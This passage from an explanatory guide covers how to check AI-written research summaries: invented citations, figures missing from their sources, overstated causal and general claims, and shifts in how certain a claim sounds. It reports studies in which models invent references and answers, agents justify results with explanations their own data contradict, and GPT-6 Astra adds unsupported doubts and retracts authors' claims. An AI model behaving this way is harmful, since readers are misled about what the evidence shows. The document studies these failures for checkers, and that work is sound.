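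### Whether the cited source exists

The reader needs to check that a quoted figure's source exists, that the source contains the figure, and that the figure measures what the text says it measures.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses, depending on the system, were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of these probably never existed, though the archive doesn't cover every page. In a separate test, the researchers let three models check their own links with a small program, and the share of dead links fell below 1%. Dead links are therefore easy to fix, though this check confirms only that a page exists.

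Invented references also reach published papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against scholarly databases. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the rise in the rate of unmatched references since before language models became common. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.21% of references on the preprint archive bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimate a total of 146,932 non-existent references for 2025.

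The excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggested more use of language models, which supports the link, though the method doesn't show that a model produced any particular reference. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026), a smaller study with manual checks, found a similar change at four computing conferences. It found no such references in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers, spread over 13 of 353 papers.

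The reader should open the document itself, because finding its title in a search engine isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

Automated detectors can also be badly wrong. An audit of 50 AI survey papers reported that 17.0% of their citations were phantoms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined that audit and classified only 13 references as fabricated or likely fabricated. Nine of them were in papers from which the earlier audit had failed to extract any citations. A flagged reference needs a manual search before anyone calls it fabricated.

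### Whether the source contains the figure

A model can report a figure that isn't in the document it was asked about. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, tested 35 open-weight models on more than 172 billion tokens (pieces of text). Roig generated the documents from a database, so the correct answers were known. Some questions were deliberately about people, things or details that the documents didn't mention.

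With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the trap questions and the median model to about 25%. These are each model's lowest rates across the settings Roig tried. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested invented answers to more than 10% of the questions, but those 11 did not include GLM 4.5, the best model at 32,000 tokens. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at the shorter length to about 70% at the longer one.

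A model could be good at finding real facts and still invent others. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions about single documents correctly but invented answers to 53% of the trap questions. A reader can run a similar test by asking a model for a figure they know the document lacks.

These rates apply only to questions that the documents don't answer. If that is one question in 20, a model with a 25% rate would invent answers to about 1.25% of all questions. The study included no proprietary models, and newer models may do better.

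Research reports are harder because the model has to find the sources as well as read them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in reports by 14 models. For the leading models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited statements. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5 Mini lowest.

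More searching was associated with a smaller share of supported statements. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they read many sources, though the researchers did not test this explanation separately.

The scores may be low partly because of how the study assigned citations. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had none, so a sentence stating the model's own conclusion could count as an unsupported quotation. A language model also did the grading, after the researchers had checked 50 to 100 of its judgments.

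The choice of automated checker can change the measured share of unsupported citations severalfold. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same cited answers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, mostly because the strict checkers rejected sound citations. On claims that people had labelled, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the supported claims, while the most lenient accepted 90% of the supported claims but also 46% of the unsupported ones. A figure such as "18% of citations are unsupported" therefore means little without the checker's name and error rates.

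Measured citation accuracy also depends on whether partial support counts. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on biomedical questions, 37.4% of 4,649 real citations fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Counting partial support as a pass gives 84.1%. Partial support is often not enough for a number, because a paper can support the direction of an effect without containing the percentage.

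Models that cite from memory are more likely to cite papers that contradict their claims. *MagTrace* (2026) tested claims about the magnetic properties of materials. Among citations to real papers with abstracts, the abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of those that a model made without searching, compared with 5% to 7% for systems that searched.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that GPT-5.6 Luna with web search opened only 19% of the pages it cited. It still overstated its sources less than most of the seven systems in the study, so the share of cited pages a system opens is not a reliable measure of its accuracy.

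People misquote sources too. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of the medical literature that put the quotation error rate at 25.4%, with about half of the errors major. A reader who uses a person's summary instead of a model's still needs to check the figures that matter.

### Whether the figure measures the same thing

A figure can appear in the source and still be misquoted. The checker should compare the unit, population, period and denominator with those in the source, and note whether the source's figure is a measurement or an estimate. Zhao and colleagues' audit includes two examples.

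The figure of 146,932 fake references in 2025 is an estimate. The researchers estimated the excess over a baseline, without identifying each reference, and extended the trend from August to the end of the year. Writing that they "found" 146,932 fake references misstates the result.

They also found that 85.3% of the non-existent references in a set of bioRxiv preprints were still there in the published versions. The set contained only preprints that later appeared in journals, so it would leave out any that journals rejected because of their references. The figure therefore can't be used as the share of fake references that peer review misses.

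Automated checkers detect changed numbers more easily than errors that require understanding what a claim means. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on 1,453 citations, many of which people had deliberately distorted. All eight had the most difficulty with errors of meaning, such as extending a finding about Twitter to all social media.

Careful writers also make these mistakes. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) checked 15 claims in its own draft criteria against their sources, and five failed. One contradicted its source and four were too broad. Two versions of the criteria also attributed the same figure to different experimental groups. Requiring an exact quotation and its location for every figure exposed these errors. A reader can ask a model for the same details, then search each source for the quotation and read the lines around it.

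### An asthma figure in a US government report

In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again Commission, a US government body, published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that several of the report's references were to studies that did not exist. Zhao and colleagues cite a news story in *Science* about these references as a documented case of hallucinated content in government policy.

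According to NOTUS, the report said that 25 to 40% of mild asthma cases were overprescribed, and cited a paper called "Overprescribing of oral corticosteroids for children with asthma". A search for the title found only the report itself, and the supposed first author, the lung specialist Harold Farber, denied writing the paper.

Citing a real paper by the same author would not have been enough to repair the claim. Farber had studied these prescriptions in one Medicaid programme in Texas, using data from 2011 to 2015, and told NOTUS that this was a poor basis for claims about national care in 2025. Anyone citing that study would still have had to check that it contained the 25 to 40% figure, and then limit the claim to the children it covered.

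## Checking causal and general claims against the study behind them

A source can contain the figure a model quotes without supporting the cause the model gives for it. A causal claim also needs evidence that rules out other explanations. Whether a study provides that evidence depends mostly on how the researchers ran it, so the checker has to read the methods as well as the result.

### Four steps

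*Narrative License*, a University of Pennsylvania web page about overstated research, gives two example sentences. The first reports that, in a sample of 80 undergraduates, those who used social media more had slightly higher anxiety scores. The second states that social media causes anxiety and explains the rise in mental health disorders among young people. A checker given the second sentence can work back to the first in four steps.

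1. Name the cause, the effect, the population and the comparison. The claimed cause is social media use, the measured effect is an anxiety score, the population is 80 students, and the comparison is between heavier and lighter users. The claim about mental health disorders already fails here, because the study measured neither disorders nor any change over the years.
2. Find the study design, usually in the methods section. The researchers compared students who used social media to different degrees, and did not assign anyone to use it more or less.
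3. Ask what else could produce the association. Anxious students may spend more time online, or loneliness may increase both anxiety and social media use.
4. Compare the wording with what the design allows. This design supports "was associated with" but not "causes".

If a model's summary omits the study's design, the checker can ask the model to quote the sentence from the methods section that states it, then check that the sentence appears in the paper. The table gives a rough guide to the fourth step.

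| Design | What else could explain the result | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | chance, or people dropping out unevenly | "reduced", for the people and conditions tested |
| Natural experiment, such as a rule that applies only above a cut-off | a failure of the assumptions behind the comparison | "reduced", with the assumptions stated |
| Study that follows people over time without assigning the cause | confounding and selection | "was followed by", "predicted" |
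| Before-and-after comparison of one group | anything else that changed in the same period | "fell after" |
| Cross-sectional study, a snapshot at one time | confounding, selection and reverse causation | "was associated with" |

*From Cluster to Claim*, a guide for biologists, recommends "is associated with" or "suggests" for descriptive results, and reserves "drives" and "mediates" for results backed by causal or functional evidence. Some journals enforce such a rule; JAMA, for example, allows causal language only for randomised trials, according to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*.

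Many phrases are less clear-cut than "causes" or "associated with". For *Causal and associational language in observational health research*, three reviewers rated how strongly abstracts in 18 leading journals implied a cause. They rated the implication as absent in 13.8% of abstracts, weak in 34.2%, moderate in 33.2% and strong in 18.7%. A checker who searches only for "cause" will therefore miss much causal language.

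Claims also get stronger when people cite one another. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the studies they cite and found that the strength of the causal language did not match in 27.2% of the guideline statements. The most common linking word was "associated" in the studies and "benefit" in the guidelines. According to the paper, a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. A guideline panel may know of other evidence, for example, but a checker would need to see it.

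### How an association can mislead

Suppose a report says that a new software filter cut false alarms by 36%. The invented data below show how many sensors gave a false alarm in one month, out of 1,000 with the filter and 1,000 without it.

| Location | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Outdoors | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
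| All sensors | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

The 36% figure is arithmetically correct, since 16% is 36% less than 25%. But the sensors with the filter did worse than those without it, both indoors and outdoors. They did better overall only because most of them were indoors, where false alarms are rarer. Location is a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the effect. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

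If half the sensors in each group had been indoors, the rates would have been 25% with the filter and 17.5% without it. This adjustment removes the effect of location, but another confounder, such as the age of the sensors, could still distort the result. Installing the filter on randomly chosen sensors would balance all such factors on average, including those nobody recorded.

Splitting the data into groups can also introduce an error. Suppose a filter prevents false alarms by screening out weak signals. If a team testing the filter compares only sensors that passed on the same number of weak signals, it removes much of the effect it wants to measure. Bailey, Jung and colleagues list both too little and too much statistical control among the obstacles to causal conclusions in *Causal inference on human behaviour*. A report that adjusts for other factors should therefore name them, so that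 a reader can judge whether each one came before the supposed cause or resulted from it.

In reverse causation, the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. For example, if sites with overloaded operators have more false alarms, the false alarms may be overloading the operators. Records that show which came first can help settle this, but data from a single point in time usually can't.

The way cases are selected can create an association. Suppose a company reviews an incident only if it involved a software fault or an overloaded operator. Every reviewed incident without a software fault must then have involved overload. In the reviews, overload will seem more common when the software works, even if the two are unrelated across all incidents. This is an example of Berkson's paradox. A model that reads only the reviews has no information about the incidents that weren't reviewed, so the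 checker has to ask how cases got into the data.

Analyses from the Nurses' Health Study linked oestrogen therapy after menopause to lower cardiovascular risk. Randomised trials later found the opposite, with benefits only for younger women, as the website Silicon Canals recounts. A summary that reported the early figures correctly could still have given bad medical advice.

### Causal wording in published abstracts

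Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania measured how often abstracts claim more than the study's design supports. Their paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) quotes the paper's abstract, and Silicon Canals describes the study's methods and results in detail.

The team collected 194,631 social science articles from 1980 to 2024 that appeared to rely only on cross-sectional data. It excluded designs that can support causal claims under stated assumptions. About 46% of the articles used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The share stayed near 20% until 2000 and had passed 60% by 2024.

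The classifier that did the labelling probably missed some causal language, because the team found that its training labels missed some that experts had identified. The sorting by study design was less reliable. Two of the researchers read a sample from prestigious journals and found that only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the others may have had better grounds for causal wording, so 46% is not an exact rate of unjustified claims.

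A checker therefore can't treat a causal sentence in an abstract as evidence of a cause, even in a highly ranked journal. Causal language was more common in journals above the median rank (54.4%) than in those below it (43.3%). A descriptive abstract also doesn't guarantee that the full text avoids causal claims. The team compared abstracts with full texts for a small set of articles, and 11 of the 25 with purely descriptive abstracts made a matching causal claim in the full text.

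### What happens when people and models summarise these abstracts

Isch and colleagues then gave 28 abstracts with causal phrasing to 1,105 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Most participants saw one of four versions and summarised the study in their own words. The team also had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, summarise the same material. The table gives the share of summaries that made a causal claim.

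| Version | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| original abstract | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| abstract rewritten in associational language | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| original with a note on the limits of the method | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| original with the note and "AI" feedback on its problems | 59.4% | 30.3% |

The rewrite worked best for people, while the note and feedback worked best for GPT-4.1. The two experiments used different questions, so we can't tell from the table whether people or the model were more careful. All 28 abstracts originally had causal phrasing, so 99.3% is not GPT-4.1's rate for abstracts in general.

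GPT-4.1 added a causal claim to 89.8% of its summaries of the rewritten abstracts, which made none. This is the most worrying figure for anyone who relies on summaries, because it means careful wording in the source gives little protection, at least with this model.

The note changed people's direct judgments more than their summaries. It made participants less likely to agree that a study provided causal evidence, though on average they still agreed, and its effect on their summaries could have been due to chance. In a third test, the team asked participants whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome, and none of the three altered versions made a detectable difference to their answers. Someone who adds "this study is observational" to a report should therefore also rewrite its causal sentences.

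A follow-up tested GPT-4.1 and four other models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on 100 articles with four prompts. When the prompt asked for plain language or for the real-world significance of the findings, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. Such requests are common. *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, an article from the researchers' own school, the Annenberg School for Communication, also warns about them.

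An explicit request for caution had the opposite effect, and causal language appeared in 5.0% of summaries on average. According to Silicon Canals, the paper's main text says that every model except GPT-4.1 improved, while a figure caption mentions no exception. Giving the models the full text instead of the abstract made no detectable difference, so users can't expect a model to correct an overstated abstract just because the model was also given the methods section.

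According to the University of Pennsylvania page, models can also describe the same paper differently depending on the attitudes of the person asking. A checker should therefore ask what a study found without saying what answer they expect.

### Findings stated too broadly

A summary can claim too much without overstating causation. Suppose a trial found that a given dose of a drug lowered blood sugar in 150 teenagers over 26 weeks. The summary "The drug lowers blood sugar" leaves out the age group, the duration and the dose. Linguists call such sentences generics, meaning that they make a claim about a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers.

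Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic claim, used the present tense or recommended an action. For example, "aspirin is less effective" is generalised, while "aspirin resulted in more blood clots" applies only to the patients in a trial.

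For 100 medical articles, the study also included expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% interval, 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which readers can easily misunderstand. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the experts' summaries were generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries were, which is less than twice as often. Journal Watch authors are specialists writing for other specialists, and press officers might generalise more.

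Across the models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.90 times as high when the prompt asked them not to introduce any inaccuracies as when it simply asked for a summary. The next table shows the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already contained a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Simple request | Step-by-step request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
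| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Unlike the other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised least often when the prompt asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models and the abstracts in how often they generalised. This doesn't mean the models were faithful, since 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries were generalised with the simple request, twice the share of the abstracts. All of these models now have successors.

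### Abstracts as a yardstick

Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source text and did not assess whether the source's own conclusions were justified. Of the 200 abstracts in the study, 54% already contained a generalised conclusion. A summary passed if it copied an unjustified generalisation from its source and failed if it added one that strong evidence supported. This is a serious weakness for measuring whether summaries are true, because Isch and colleagues found that so many abstracts overstate their results. It matters less for measuring whether models change what they summarise, because a user who asks for a summary has not asked for broader conclusions.

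The measure also depends heavily on grammar. Generics are by definition in the present tense, so a past-tense conclusion can hardly count as generalised unless it recommends something. For the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a generalised conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Some of these changes are minor. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and a model wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Others could affect treatment, as when DeepSeek changed a finding that a procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" to a claim that it "is a safe and effective treatment option".

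In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice such changes by asking 432 people to rate how widely 18 research conclusions applied, each written in one of three forms. On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and versions with "might" or "the study suggests" scored 0.30 lower. People also found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible than the generics.

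Readers also interpreted the same generic differently. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated generics 0.32 points narrower and biomedical researchers 0.48 points narrower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.53 points broader. A scientist may therefore write "statins reduce heart attacks" with a narrower meaning than the public will take from it.

When asked how best to report a moderate effect, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose a bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often giving clarity and confidence as the reason. DeepSeek mostly chose "suggests", as people did. These choices fit the earlier finding that models often write generics, though they don't show what a model will write in a summary.

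A checker can repair a general claim by restoring what the source says about the sample, the dose or setting, the period and the comparison. If the source says "some patients" or gives a percentage, the checker should restore that too.

### Why a request for accuracy failed and a request for caution worked

The two results look contradictory because the studies measured different things. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, an abstract says that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, and DeepSeek's summary says that it "is associated" with one. They counted the change to the present tense as an overgeneralisation, but a test for causal language would not have flagged it. Asking a model for caution could therefore remove causal verbs without narrowing the conclusions.

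The requests also differ in how specific they are. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't define inaccuracy, and a model may treat a broad present-tense statement as an accurate summary. A request for caution directly concerns the strength of the claims. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

Peters and Chin-Yee offer another explanation, that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They say that this is untested, and it would not explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

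The choice of models may also explain part of the difference. The models given the accuracy request dated from 2023 to early 2025, while most of those given the caution request were newer. Separating these explanations would require giving the same models both requests for the same abstracts, then scoring every summary for both causal language and breadth.

Until someone does this, a user has more reason to ask for specific features than for general accuracy. For example, a prompt can ask the model to report results in the past tense, describe the sample, and use causal verbs only where the researchers randomly assigned the cause. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers enforce the past tense automatically, though they did not test this. The user still has to check the output, because even the prompt that asked for caution left some causal claims in place.

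### Causal conclusions that models draw from data

A model that analyses data itself has no abstract to copy from, so it has to draw any causal conclusion itself. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a test of whether models notice problems such as confounding and selection bias. It has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets, and the researchers know the true causes because they wrote the equations that generated the data.

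Researchers gave the drink in a health dataset two different names. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that it was beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. Each model was therefore right for two of the four combinations of name and result, which is no better than chance.

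This suggests an easy way to check a causal claim based on a table of data, which is to replace the column names with neutral ones, such as A and B, and ask again. If the conclusion changes, the model was relying at least partly on the names. An unchanged conclusion may still be wrong, as Claude's answers show.

Across the whole test, the ten models scored between 14% and 41% when they answered directly from the data. These scores are shares of the available points, not of correct conclusions, because models earned points for steps such as naming the confounder and adjusting for it. GPT-4o graded the answers. On 150 answers, its scores differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the maximum.

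Most of the stronger models did better when they could write code. GPT-4.1's average rose from 25% to 37%, and its score on confounding and selection rose from 17% to 47%. Some small models did worse with code, partly because their programs failed to run.

Hints made a larger difference. GPT-4.1 with code scored 58% on the questions with the most guidance and 20% on those with no hints. For Simpson's paradox, the most guidance meant naming the confounder and including an instruction to adjust for it. Some of the gap may be due to the marking, because the questions with more guidance also asked for details, such as confidence intervals, that could earn points. It is still better to ask about particular confounders than to ask only whether A causes B. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably score higher.

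### Explanations that an agent's own data contradict

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied agents that produced a correct result but explained it wrongly. The agents used a physics simulation to find a way to distinguish electrons from muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The research question was whether the arrival times of light at a detector in ice could distinguish them, but some agents chose other measures, such as the amount of light. An answer counted as correct if rerunning the agent's method on the agent's own data reproduced the claimed result.

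Claude Opus 4.6 did the task 20 times, and in four runs it justified a correct result with an explanation that its own data contradicted. Two Gemini 2.5 models did the same in three of eight runs. Three of Opus's four cases came from the five runs in which it had to choose a method without guidance. When the prompt supplied a good method, Opus applied it correctly in all five runs.

All three unguided runs wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper first burst of light than muons. Each agent based this on the share of light that arrived in the first 20 to 25% of an event's duration, which at a distance of 10 metres averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. Muons produce the sharper burst when the share is measured within a fixed window of one nanosecond, where it was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

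The agents' measure was misleading because electron events contained about eight times as much light as the other kind. With so many arrivals, a few very late ones usually stretched the event's duration, so most of the light fell into its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event had little light, the difference disappeared. An agent that tested only at 10 metres could have separated the particles reliably at that distance but would have been wrong about why the method worked.

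In another run, the prompt included a false statement about electrons, which the agent checked against its data and correctly rejected. The agent then defended its choice of method by saying that muon light has a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres. Correcting someone else's error is therefore weak evidence that a model has checked its own explanation.

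Eulig proposes turning the explanation into a prediction about conditions the agent did not use to support it, then checking the data. In the alert example, if operators had been overloaded, false alarms should have fallen more on busy shifts than on quiet ones. If they fell by the same amount on both, the explanation fails. If they fell more on busy shifts, the explanation remains possible, but so does any other that predicts the same pattern, such as a faulty sensor that is switched on only at busy times.

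This test caught four of the seven cases. A second test, which recalculated a measure already known to work, caught the other three. Eulig designed both after classifying the runs, so catching all seven doesn't show how many new errors they would catch. The second test also needs someone who already knows the right measure. Eulig classified all the runs alone and presents the study as evidence that the problem exists, without estimating how common it is.

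*Unsatz* (November 2026), a larger study, found a related weakness when it had nine models run experiments in 80 simulated worlds and work out the rules behind them. GPT solved 39 of the 64 worlds with no random element, Claude solved 31, and a set of conventional statistical and neural methods together solved 14.

Most failures came from choosing the wrong kind of rule. In 268 of 490 failed attempts, the correct rule could pass the hidden tests when fitted to the agent's own experiments. Better data rarely made a wrong rule work. When the researchers fitted failed programs to GPT's experiments from worlds it had solved, only 11 of 197 passed. The agents also tended to choose between versions of a rule by how well each fitted existing data instead of how well it predicted new results. A good fit to existing data is therefore weak support for an agent's explanation.

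*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that agents should inspect data and explain methods, but leave causal claims to formal algorithms, stated assumptions and human experts. This would stop a model from presenting an association it picked up from text as evidence of a cause. It would also discard useful proposals, since the best agents in *Unsatz* found far more correct rules than the conventional methods did. But those agents could run experiments, while many people who ask a model about causes have only observational data. In that case, the model's explanation should stay labelled as a hypothesis until someone tests it on data the model did not use.

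## Checking whether a rewrite changed how certain a claim sounds

A language model can turn a hypothesis into a conclusion when it rephrases a sentence. In one chest X-ray report, a radiologist described extra empty space behind the breastbone as possibly due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other diagnoses. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, left out "possibly" when it paraphrased the sentence, so it stated the disease as the cause. Both versions mention the same finding and the same disease, so someone checking only those facts would accept the paraphrase. But a clinician relying on it might start treating the disease before considering the other diagnoses.

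*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce certainty distortion, which occurs when a rewrite meant to keep a claim's meaning changes how certain the claim sounds.

### Measuring the change

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For a source s and its rewrite r, the change is

δ = c(r) − c(s)

Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It has an upward part, CD↑, which is the share of pairs with δ above zero, and a downward part, CD↓, which is the share with δ below zero:

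CD = CD↑ + CD↓

If a model makes 30 of 100 sentences more certain and 15 less certain, CD is 45%. A slight change counts as much as a large one.

Nobody can observe c(x) directly, so Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini judge which of the two texts sounded more certain. Classifiers that score each text separately had missed many increases in certainty. One gave 0.997 to a sentence with "suggested" and 0.999 to a version with "strongly support". The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, without knowing which text was the source. If it picked a different text each time, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged. This happened with 7% to 13% of the paraphrased scientific findings, depending on the model.

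To validate the judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 between a typical person's ratings and the average of the others. The judge therefore predicts how readers will take a sentence at least as well as a single reader does, though a single reader predicts this poorly.

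Averaging over many sentences doesn't remove this problem, because every change the judge wrongly detects adds to CD. In a test with an earlier prompt, the judge found a change in 13 of 100 pairs written to sound equally certain. False detections could therefore account for most of a measured rate near 13%, but not for most of a rate of 75%.

### How often models raised or lowered certainty

Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They also rewrote the findings in the style of *The New York Times* and put the radiology sentences into simpler language. The table gives CD for each task, and its last two columns give the number of increases for each decrease.

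| Model | Average | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, findings | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.0% | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.5% | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
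| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7% | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In both fields, three of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama was the main exception, since it lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised their certainty.

Most of the changes were small. When the researchers counted only pairs in which one text was "clearly" more certain, the rates for news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still clearly increased certainty more often than they clearly decreased it.

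News rewriting produced the most distortion, partly because models borrowed phrases from science journalism. In one source sentence, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can be used to make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that scientists "have discovered" this, while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence". The same judge found a change in 23.9% of the sentences journalists had written about these findings. The journalists may have had other information and aims, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the models did more than copy the genre's habits.

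Belem and colleagues suggest that scientific findings changed more than radiology sentences because models were trained on many similar scientific claims and fall back on familiar wording. The prompts may also explain the difference. The prompt for paraphrasing findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which would push models to replace the source's hedges, while the radiology prompt had no such instruction. The researchers tested neither explanation.

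People often ask for a rewrite of a whole document, not just a sentence. When the models paraphrased or summarized full abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers had not checked the judge for this task against human readers, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

### Repeated paraphrasing and prompts

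Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first round. For radiology sentences, certainty kept rising. The share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain went from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". An editor who compares each draft only with the previous one could miss the total change.

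Prompting reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average CD fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrased findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. However, about four in ten rewrites still changed the degree of certainty, so this overall balance does not make any particular sentence reliable.

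Making the models always choose their most probable next word, a setting that people often use to make output more predictable, increased distortion.

### Adding unsupported caution

Models can also make claims sound less certain than their authors intended. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs so that they would "hold up under peer review". The paragraphs came from 20 computer science papers that predate the release of ChatGPT. Each model received only the paragraph and a note on where it appeared in the paper.

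Another model then counted ungrounded qualifications, meaning doubts or limits that nothing in the writer's material supported. The authors' paragraphs contained 0.04 per 100 words. The rate was 0.05 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.10 for GPT-5.2, 0.29 for GPT-5.5 and 0.94 for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, meaning it said they were false, unproven or true only in a narrower form. No other model retracted more than 1%. One paper's authors wrote that their results "imply that ACML is a general model", but GPT-6 Astra wrote that the findings "do not establish general applicability".

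The next table shows how GPT-6 Astra responded to other requests. A claim counts as softened if the rewrite made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings. These prompts also banned new results, which may be why the peer-review request led to a lower retraction rate than the original 7.9%.

| Request to GPT-6 Astra | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
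| Maximize the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

Requests only to polish triggered almost no retractions, and none of the 12 models added ungrounded qualifications in response. The request for scientific accuracy, which doesn't mention reviewers, had about the same effect as the one for peer review. Models seem to retract or qualify claims when asked to check them, and most of all when the prompt mentions a reviewer's concerns.

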